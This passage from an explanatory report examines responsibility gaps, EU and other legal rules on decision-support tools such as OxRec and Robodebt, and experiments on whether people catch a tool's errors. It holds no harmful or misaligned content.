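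The argument is strongest against updating models. In the hypothetical hospital that refits its model every month, a patient who would have triggered a warning in March did not trigger one in May. If that patient goes home without follow-up and comes back seriously ill, the developer can say that the model it delivered would have given a warning, and the hospital can say that nobody on its staff changed anything.

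These excuses are weak if someone could have looked at the new weights before they went live. The hospital's model has only two numbers, so a review would take minutes. If each update is reviewed before it goes live, the model is in effect a series of fixed fitted models, each approved by a person. The excuses are stronger if the software refits hundreds of decision trees every night. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may replace a model within weeks, before anyone can complete a full review. If a system can rewrite its own program during use, people may be unable to tell afterwards which code was running.

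### Choosing to use an unpredictable tool

Somebody still decided to let the decision trees refit every night without a review. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that such decisions can make people responsible for what an unpredictable system does. On the paper's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible for what it does. In one example, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail, without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer is clearly to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. So is someone who knows of a high risk and ignores it, or who wants to cause harm.

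People who believe in a responsibility gap therefore face a dilemma. If they claim that a system's autonomy excuses even careless people, their view is implausible. If they claim that it excuses only careful people, they have to describe a case in which someone took proper care, the system caused harm, and the person would have been to blame if an ordinary machine had caused the same harm. Königs does not rule out such cases but thinks nobody has yet specified one.

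Decision-support systems can make it hard to find the person responsible for an error. Suppose a hospital tests an updating model, reviews every refit and monitors the outcomes, and the model still misses a patient who dies. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the same could happen with a non-learning system such as NEWS, so the absence of blame is not due to the learning. If the hospital skipped the reviews, it was careless. Blame is harder to assign when no one yet knows how much care is enough. The philosophers Simpson and Müller compared AI with bridges. A bridge can collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that lawyers are still debating whether anyone can set comparable standards of reasonable care for AI.

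Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further than Königs and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all, arguing that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process. This view has some support, because a court or hospital that adopts a new kind of tool can decide in advance who will answer for its errors. But a person who agrees to answer for a tool they cannot check may still not deserve blame when it fails.

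Königs also argues that responsibility gaps, if they exist, are not much to worry about. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that this position is unstable, because anyone who understands responsibility cannot be indifferent to a real gap in it. The objection seems right about blame, but Königs distinguishes being blameworthy from owing a victim compensation, and a hospital could owe compensation even where nobody deserves blame.

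### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Königs are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people also expect other things of each other, and that a decision system can undermine each of these separately. The first two columns of the table follow their definitions, and the other columns apply them to the tools compared here.

| Gap | What is missing | How a non-learning tool can cause it | What an updating model adds |
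|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who could have foreseen or prevented the harm | Many people each contribute a small part of the error | The model may behave in ways that nobody has tested |
| Moral accountability | Reasons that people can give each other for their decisions | A doctor relies on a score without knowing what produced it | The same facts may produce a different score next month |
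| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can get from a public body | A contractor keeps the formula secret | The public body may not have kept the version it used |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | Nobody has the job of testing the software | Nobody has the job of reviewing refits |

All of these gaps can arise without a learning system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that large bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before AI, because so many people contribute to each decision. They also describe how officials who met citizens in person once had considerable freedom to decide individual cases, and how digital systems shifted much of that freedom to the programmers who translate the law into code and the analysts who supply the data. These programmers and analysts often work for private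 companies, and citizens rarely know who they are.

Fixing one gap can leave the others open. A screen that lists the main reasons for a score helps a doctor explain a decision to a patient, but it does not give anyone the job of testing the software. The problem with OxRec was mostly a lack of active responsibility, since nobody was in charge of the probation service's tools. In Robodebt, several officials could have been blamed, because they knew of the legal problem and let the scheme continue.

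### Blame for people with little control

When something goes wrong, the public often blames the person nearest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, a human operator with limited control may absorb the blame, which protects the technology instead.

Elish's first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve that should have closed stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. Workers had also left other valves shut after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in one of the tanks and relied on a misleading indicator. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. Within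 two weeks, a newspaper headline attributed the accident mainly to human error, although the control room was badly designed and managers had ignored recurring problems with a clogged filter.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a phone and that Uber had set emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly at fault, but so were people who had more influence over how the car behaved.

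Elish selected a few famous accidents, so the paper cannot show how often this happens. The Three Mile Island systems did not learn, which suggests that the danger comes from how an organisation divides control and blame, whatever the type of software. Organisations often divide them badly when they use decision-support systems. The systems' instructions usually leave the final decision to the user, as the NEWS guidance does. A nurse with time, training and the backing of senior doctors can really make that decision, but for a junior nurse with twenty patients and no such backing, the instructions mainly determine who will get the blame.

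### What counts as meaningful control

In the debate on autonomous weapons, this problem is discussed as one of "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks. States broadly agree on the ideal, but they have no common definition, and the term has not entered the laws of war.

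The phrase "meaningful human control" includes the word "meaningful" because a person's presence is not enough. Someone who presses a button to attack whenever a light comes on takes part in the attack without controlling it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) makes the same point about people who supervise systems too fast or too large for them to follow.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the slogan "meaningful human control" into two conditions. They started from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. In that theory, whatever leads a person to act must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a stranger outside who needs help and be unable to leave the house. This person recognises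 the reason to help but cannot act on it, and so lacks the kind of control that responsibility requires.

The first condition for a machine is **tracking**. A decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons" that matter in the case. One can test this by asking whether the system's behaviour would change to match if a morally relevant fact were different, and stay the same if only an irrelevant fact were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that would fail this test. It correctly told wolves from huskies in its test photographs by detecting snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

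The second condition, **tracing**, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can justly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be in control when the harm occurs. For example, drunk drivers may be unable to avoid a crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

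Both conditions are necessary, but neither guarantees a good outcome, because a system could respond perfectly to the reasons of people with bad aims. The relevant reasons may be those of a lawmaker or designer rather than the user. An interview study with doctors, *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, applies the two conditions to clinical decision support, so their use is not limited to weapons.

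### One bail decision with three tools

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The defendant has missed two court hearings in the past two years, one while in hospital and the other because the court sent the notice to an old address. The court uses software to predict whether defendants will attend their hearings.

A hand-written rule tool adds two points for each missed hearing and recommends detention at four points. A fixed model, fitted to several thousand earlier cases, estimates a 38% risk that the defendant will miss a hearing and recommends detention at 35% or above. An updating model gave the same estimate in March, but the court has since begun sending text reminders, and fewer people miss their hearings. After its latest refit, the updating model estimates a 29% risk and recommends release.

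| Tool | Advice | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule tool | Detain | Fails: the reason for an absence makes no difference | Met if the people who chose the points understood their effects |
| Fixed fitted model | Detain | Fails in the same way | Met if someone understood both the model and its use in this court |
| Updating model | Release | Partly met: it reflects the reminders but not the reasons for absence | Fails if nobody reviewed the latest refit |

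Responsibility for the rule tool is easy to trace. The committee that chose the points can explain them, knew that judges would detain people partly because of them, and can answer criticism. The judge can see exactly how the defendant reached four points. But someone who skipped both hearings to escape trial would get the same four points as someone who missed them because they were in hospital. Most people would consider that difference important, and the tool cannot respond to it because its rules leave it out. A tool can therefore be fully readable, and have designers who accept responsibility for it, without being under meaningful human control.

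The fixed fitted model has no information about the reasons either. It may also have learned something that is only correlated with missed hearings, as the snow was with wolves. If defendants without a recorded phone number missed more hearings in the past, the model may rate defendants without one as higher risk even when a clerk forgot to enter it. How well an error can be traced depends on how the court obtained the model. If the vendor keeps the weights secret and the court never tested the model on local defendants, nobody understands how the model fits with the court's work, even if the vendor understands the model and the court understands its own work.

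Of the three models, only the updating one reflects the fact that the reminders have made absences less likely. But in March it would have recommended detention for a defendant with the same history, and somebody should be able to explain the difference. A court official who examines each refit before it goes live can do so, but without that review, this morning's advice came from a model that nobody understood.

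In practice, the judge is also part of the system. If the judge reads the hospital's letter and releases the defendant against the rule tool's advice, the court as a whole has responded to the right reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A judge could ask whether the software can record why a defendant was absent, and what happens to that information.

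The two conditions leave some disagreements open. A legislature might have decided that courts should ignore all excuses so that they treat everyone alike. The rule tool would then respond to the legislature's reasons, and someone who called the tool a failure would really be objecting to the law. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* raises another problem, which is that the relevant reasons may not settle the matter. If the case for release is about as strong as the case for detention, responding to the reasons does not determine which the tool, or the judge, should choose.

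### Reconstructing a decision from its records

Tracing a past decision also requires evidence of what the tool did. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) lists six things a record should contain: the data and context, the logic the system applied, the thresholds, signs of how reliable the output was, any human override or referral, and a secure record of times and sequence. The paper then rates how much of this evidence different kinds of system produce simply by running.

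| Kind of system | Items available without extra logging | Score if partly available items count as half |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 5 of 6 | 0.92 |
| Fitted model combined with rules | 3 of 6 | 0.75 |
| Fitted model with human review | 1 of 6 | 0.58 |
| Several AI agents that delegate tasks to each other | 0 of 6 | 0.17 |

Hand-written rules score best on both measures, but the gap is much smaller when partly available items are counted. An organisation using a fitted model can fill in much of what is missing by keeping better logs. With several AI agents, some items cannot be recovered, because the decision emerges from many steps and there is no single threshold to record. These ratings are one researcher's analysis of how the systems work, not an examination of any organisation's records. Solozobov also leaves out models that keep learning while in use, because their past logic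 is harder to recover.

The basic requirement for an updating model is to keep every version. This takes little storage if the model is small. Ten years of monthly refits at the hypothetical hospital would produce 240 numbers. The court in the bail example would need the weights in force that day, the facts the clerk entered, the 35% limit, the resulting percentage and the judge's reasons.

Complete records can still hide an error. Solozobov gives the example of a fraud-detection system that receives a customer's transactions late. The customer would have scored 0.85 with current data, but the system gives 0.62, which is below the threshold for review, so nobody opens a case. The stored record looks just like an honest customer's. Similarly, records of human review show that someone approved the output, but not whether that person thought about it.

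### Who pays under EU law

Liability law can require someone to pay for harm without deciding who deserves blame. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The old rules continue to cover earlier products.

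The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not distinguish between hand-written rules and fitted weights. Information alone is not a product, so the directive does not cover the printed NEWS chart, but it does cover a commercial app that calculates the score.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, required courts to consider "any ability to continue to learn after deployment". The final directive also mentions new features that a product acquires later. Under its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias treated unpredictability as a reason to excuse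 the manufacturer, whereas the directive treats it as a risk the manufacturer chose to create. Injured people do not have to prove fault.

Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they first sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that is still under their control, or if they failed to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer may therefore be liable for leaving a frozen model unchanged after drift has made it dangerous. Manufacturers of learning systems may also be able to defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control, although member states may restrict this defence.

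Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so it helps little if nobody kept the old weights.

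The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. A patient harmed by a faulty sepsis alert could claim. A defendant jailed for a month on a tool's recommendation could not claim for lost liberty or wages alone, and the directive would not have covered Robodebt's false debts.

A second proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these cases. It covered fault-based claims, including those against organisations that use AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a person's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The jailed defendant must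 therefore rely on national law and, where that law requires fault, prove who was at fault and how that fault affected the tool's advice.

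## Which tools do AI laws cover, and what human oversight do they require?

Product liability law compensates people after a tool has harmed them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties in advance, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight, but only for software that meets its definition of an AI system. In the Netherlands, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that OxRec meets the definition and that the probation service's three tools for sex offenders do not. A man accused of a sexual offence may receive scores from both kinds of tool, so the Act would protect him against errors in one score but not in the other. Other laws depend less on a tool's technique. EU data protection law and a Canadian directive apply according to the decision a tool affects, and an American test depends on whether a doctor can check the advice.

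### The definition of an AI system

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, divide the definition in Article 3(1) of the Act into seven elements. The last column gives the Inspectorate's findings on OxRec.

| Element | Meaning | OxRec |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | It runs on a computer | Yes |
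| Autonomy | It can produce an output that no person has specified exactly | Yes: an officer enters the answers and the software calculates the risk |
| Adaptiveness | It may learn and change while in use (optional) | No |
| Objectives | It has an explicit or implicit goal | Yes: to predict reoffending |
| Inference | It infers from its input how to generate outputs | Yes: a calculation on past cases set the weights |
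| Outputs | It gives predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes: a percentage |
| Influence | Its outputs can affect physical or virtual surroundings | Yes: at least the probation service's records |

A model can count as AI under the Act whether or not it keeps updating, because the Act only requires that a system "may" adapt after deployment. The Inspectorate therefore rejected the probation service's argument that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning.

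Nearly all decision-support software has the other elements of the Act's definition of AI, so inference usually determines whether a system is covered. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists two families of techniques that allow inference: machine learning and reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded. The European Commission applies the inference requirement mainly to the period when developers build a system, so a model that learned before its release can count as AI even if its weights never change again.

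But the recital also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" that carry out operations automatically. This is hard to reconcile with the second family of techniques, because specialists supplied all of MYCIN's rules, yet the Commission lists early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI. Its example of an excluded system is a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. MYCIN chained its rules together to reach a conclusion, whereas the database carries out a single instruction. NEWS, which looks up points and adds them, seems closer to the database, but the Commission does not explain in its guidelines how much chaining turns a calculation into reasoning.

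Some fitted models fall outside the definition too. The Commission excludes simple prediction systems, whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The hypothetical hospital's readmission model could also be excluded, because it only reproduces the average rate in each group. The Act would then not cover this model, even though it refits itself every month, but would cover MYCIN, which never changed in use.

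Another passage excludes systems that improve or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". That could exempt regression models themselves, or only software that makes them run faster. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary on the draft, expected organisations to welcome an exemption for regression but found no obvious logic in which examples were exempt.

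### The dispute over OxRec

The Inspectorate classified OxRec as machine learning because its developers fitted the weights to Swedish prisoners' records labelled with whether and when each person reoffended. It found that STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 do not infer anything, because people devised their scoring.

*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, July 2026), by four Dutch professors of law, artificial intelligence and forensic mental health, finds the conclusion about OxRec plausible but less certain than the Inspectorate suggests. The professors do not think OxRec is a simple prediction system, because it combines several risk factors and an average could not replace it. Their main doubt is about its use of Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. People choose which facts a Cox model uses and how those facts combine, and the computer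 estimates only the weights. A neural network can also discover combinations by itself, such as that young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group.

That difference doesn't give a clear boundary either. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only estimates numbers within a structure people have chosen, yet computer scientists call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that whether a method is called machine learning depends partly on the discipline and the purpose. Statisticians traditionally use models to test explanations, while machine learning aims to predict new cases. OxRec predicts new cases, which fits the Act's definition, but a court could set a higher standard for inference and exclude both OxRec and the simpler kinds of machine learning.

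They are more critical of the other half of the ruling. They think recital 12's exclusion seems meant for software like the database search, and the three sex-offender tools do not work that way. The Inspectorate's own account of STATIC-99R supports this view. The developers looked for the factors most closely associated with sexual reoffending, mostly in North American data, and gave each a fixed number of points. People chose the points, but they used data to do so, so it is doubtful that people "solely" defined the rules. Users can also fill in some of these tools on paper, in which case the tools are not machine-based and the Act does not apply, even though the questions and points are the same.

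Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that both a broad and a narrow reading of "inference" in the Act cause problems. The broad reading makes it a law on statistics in general, covering everyday methods in education, finance and medicine. The narrow one excludes scores that can affect a person's liberty, even though the Act explicitly lists predicting reoffending as a high-risk use. They leave the choice to the Court of Justice of the European Union and warn that regulators in 27 countries may reach different decisions in the meantime.

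The broad reading would have a limited effect, because most duties under the Act apply only to listed uses. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. A statistics package that summarises exam results, for example, would face none. The broad reading would add a real burden in credit scoring and recruitment, which are on the list and have used simple statistical scores for decades. But an applicant rejected by such a score has much the same interest in its accuracy whether the method is old or new.

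In February 2026 the probation service was still examining whether the Act applies to its tools, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid. It paused OxRec that month but kept using its other three tools.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The Inspectorate also considered whether the Act bans OxRec. The Act prohibits AI that relies solely on profiling to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The ban does not cover OxRec because a probation officer makes the final assessment and takes other information into account. If the officer merely copied the score, the case for allowing the tool would be weaker.

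The Inspectorate therefore considers OxRec a high-risk system. Providers, the organisations that develop or supply a system, can exempt some listed uses from this category by showing that the system only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* shows that this exception does not cover systems that profile people, so the duties apply to a risk score even if it is only advisory.

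Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Some safeguards may be part of the software, while others may be instructions for the organisation that uses it. The law firm DLA Piper lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong
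- interpret the output
- disregard or override the output
- interrupt the system where necessary

Article 26 adds that the organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

OxRec would have had trouble meeting these requirements, because officers could not see its weights and their training encouraged them to trust the score.

Successful oversight is harder to define, because Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address oversight requirements like these. An inspector can confirm that a system has an override button and that staff attended a course, but neither shows that anyone would notice a wrong score.

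Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This clearly covers software that keeps sending police to the same district. The rule applies less clearly to the hospital whose alerts prevented deaths, because those alerts were correct. A court might call the refitted model's low risk estimates biased, but the text is unclear on this.

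The other rule requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the system must first pass it before going on the market. According to *Recital 128*, changes that a system learns in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. This resembles the FDA's change control plans. For example, the supplier of the hospital's monthly refit might declare that the weight for an earlier admission will stay between 0.5 and 1.5. April's fall from 1.35 to 0.81 would then need no new assessment, but a fall to 0.3 probably would.

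### Later dates and old systems

Few of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as policing and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment left the definition of an AI system and the text of Article 14 unchanged, but it weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations must now take measures that support their staff in learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

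Systems already in use before these dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so OxRec would come under the full rules 12 years after its launch. A private company has no such deadline and could keep using a credit model from 2026 indefinitely without the high-risk duties, provided the design stays the same. The company therefore has a reason to leave an old model alone even when drift has made it inaccurate. It is unclear whether refitting the weights counts as a significant design change.

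### Laws that look at the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts automated decisions whether or not the software uses machine learning. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

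The word "solely" is the weak point, since an organisation can argue that an employee made the final decision. The Court of Justice restricted this argument in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA maintained that the decision was the bank's. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Under a different ruling, the rules on automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA to explain the score, and the bank did not know how it had been calculated.

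In a second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled in February 2025 that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

It can be difficult to establish how strongly an organisation draws on a score. Probation officers agreed with the sex-offender tools in 82.1% of cases, even more often than with OxRec, but this does not prove that they relied on the tools. The Inspectorate cites a study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in which OxRec and criminal history had the most influence on officers' overall judgements, and OxRec was the most important factor for violent reoffending. The university nevertheless concluded that OxRec was not decisive, and the Inspectorate did not examine how much weight judges gave the advice. A court applying the SCHUFA test to OxRec could therefore decide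 either way.

The GDPR applies to all four tools in the same way. The probation service should have carried out a data protection impact assessment for each tool but had not done any. According to a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the government has also promised to explain how Preselect Recidive, a statistical model of reoffending by young people, meets the data protection authority's conditions for automated risk selection. Those conditions come from the GDPR, so they apply whether or not the model counts as AI.

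Canada's Treasury Board issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and has since revised it. The directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, and its definition explicitly includes rule-based systems and regression as well as machine learning. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects are. Software at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels people must intervene at specified points and make the final decision. Departments must also test systems before launch, monitor their outcomes, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

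### The American test for clinical advice

Whether US law treats decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on whether the user can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as a patient's records, and it must support or advise a health professional. That professional must also be able to review the basis of the advice independently, so as not to rely primarily on the advice itself.

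The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. It expects makers to meet the last condition by describing, in plain language, the method, data and testing behind the advice. Fitted models and hand-written rule tools can each pass or fail. The agency considers that clinicians who must act at once have no time to review the advice, so it treats an urgent sepsis alarm as a device, however simple the formula. The same reasoning could apply to a computerised version of NEWS, even though any nurse can check its addition.

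The revised guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, as the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could help a system like Gárate and colleagues', which names one class of antibiotic or abstains. The test gives makers a reason to disclose how their software works, but it covers only what makers intend and provide, not whether doctors read that information.

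### Technique or decision?

The next table shows how the two EU laws and the Canadian directive would apply to tools from the Dutch and Australian cases, assuming an organisation used each tool for a decision the law covers.

| Tool | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec | Covered, according to the Inspectorate | Covered if the decision draws strongly on the score | Covered |
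| STATIC-99R in software | Not covered, according to the Inspectorate, but disputed | Same test as for OxRec | Covered |
| STATIC-99R on paper | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Robodebt's income averaging | Almost certainly not covered | Covered where no official checked the debt | Covered |

Robodebt is the strongest argument against a law based on technique. The AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits as high-risk, but it would not have covered Robodebt, because dividing a yearly income by 26 is a rule that people defined. The Act would have protected people assessed by a more accurate fitted model, but not the scheme's victims. A developer could also try to avoid the Act by fitting a model, rounding its weights to whole points, having a committee adopt them, and then arguing that people had devised the score.

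A law on AI has advantages. Its rules on training data and feedback loops address problems that a hand-written formula does not have. It also places duties on developers before anyone uses a tool, and it covers advice even when a person really makes the decision. Article 22 does not cover such advice, and a bank might try to escape the SCHUFA ruling by having staff overturn a few scores each month. Canada's directive avoids this problem by also covering tools that only assist a human decision-maker, but it binds only federal departments, and they assess their own impact level.

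Many basic safeguards have little to do with learning. A programmer could have swapped two formulas in the STATIC-99R software as easily as in OxRec, and testing would have been just as useful. It therefore makes more sense to base the duties to test a tool, explain its results and hear objections on how serious the decision is than on whether the tool learns, with additional duties for fitted and updating models. Courts could then protect a defendant without first deciding whether a regression from the 1970s is artificial intelligence. More organisations would have to test simple scores and spreadsheets, but limiting the duties to serious decisions would contain the extra work.

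## Can people recognise and correct a tool's mistakes?

Several of these laws rely on people to disregard a tool when it is wrong. People can also override correct outputs, so the power to override improves decisions only if they can tell which outputs are wrong. In most experiments, they could do this only partly. People usually made better decisions with a tool than without one, but when the tool was more accurate than they were, they tended to do worse than the tool alone. Staff at a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania often resisted faulty scores, probably because they had other information about each family.

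### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a tool answers yes or no and is right with probability *a*. A person who uses it corrects a share *d* of its errors but also overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. With only two possible answers, departing from a wrong one always gives the right one, so

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

If the tool is 85% accurate, it gets 850 of 1,000 decisions right and 150 wrong. A person who corrects half of the errors (*d* = 0.5) and overturns a tenth of the correct outputs (*f* = 0.1) fixes 75 errors and introduces 85. Joint accuracy is 84%, slightly below the tool's own, even though this person is five times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

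Overriding helps only if the decisions rescued outnumber those spoiled, which means that

*d* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

| Tool's accuracy | Ratio *d*/*f* needed | Joint accuracy if *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 74% |
| 75% | 3 | 80% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 84% |
| 95% | 19 | 88% |

The same person raises the weakest tool's accuracy by 14 percentage points and lowers the strongest tool's by 7. In practice, *d* and *f* also depend on the tool, because people may check less carefully when it is usually right.

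The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of their quality. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) that if a tool is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow it in two-thirds, joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on whether people override correct outputs or errors. The Dutch probation officers' final judgement differed from OxRec's in 22% of cases, but that figure cannot show whether the officers improved on the tool's judgement.

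In the same paper, 121 laypeople decided on 12 loan applications with advice that was right for eight of them. People who also saw the predicted profit or loss from each option followed the advice more often, especially when it was wrong. This was a small pilot, but it shows how extra information can raise trust in a tool without helping people judge when to trust it.

### A tool that gets worse during use

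Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a tool malfunctions. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions said that the software had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers had set it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

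Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the software in the first block, where the formula implies that they rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct outputs, depending on how many of its errors they caught. In the last block every output was wrong, so joint accuracy equals *d*, the share of wrong outputs that participants rejected (58%).

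Half of the participants judged each recording before they saw the software's answer. The accuracy of these first judgements did not fall significantly from block to block, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last three blocks, the first judgements were also more accurate than the judgements people made with the software, so people would have done better to ignore the software.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the software had got worse, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the software. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the software. The experiment exaggerated the failure, since few tools go from 90% to zero within an hour, and participants had no patient to examine. But a milder fault would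 probably be harder to notice, and doctors on a ward have less time. Longer experience may not solve the problem either, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

People also reject good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, software correctly identified every confirmed case of a serious heart-valve disease in a selected group of patients, while cardiologists working without it misdiagnosed 20.6%. The software's advice made their reporting faster and more consistent, but it changed their reports little, so they gained little of its advantage in accuracy. The most experienced cardiologists were the least affected.

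### Does it help to see how a model works?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, on whether seeing a model's weights helps people notice its mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model that stayed fixed after fitting. For some, the model used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

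People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. The model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

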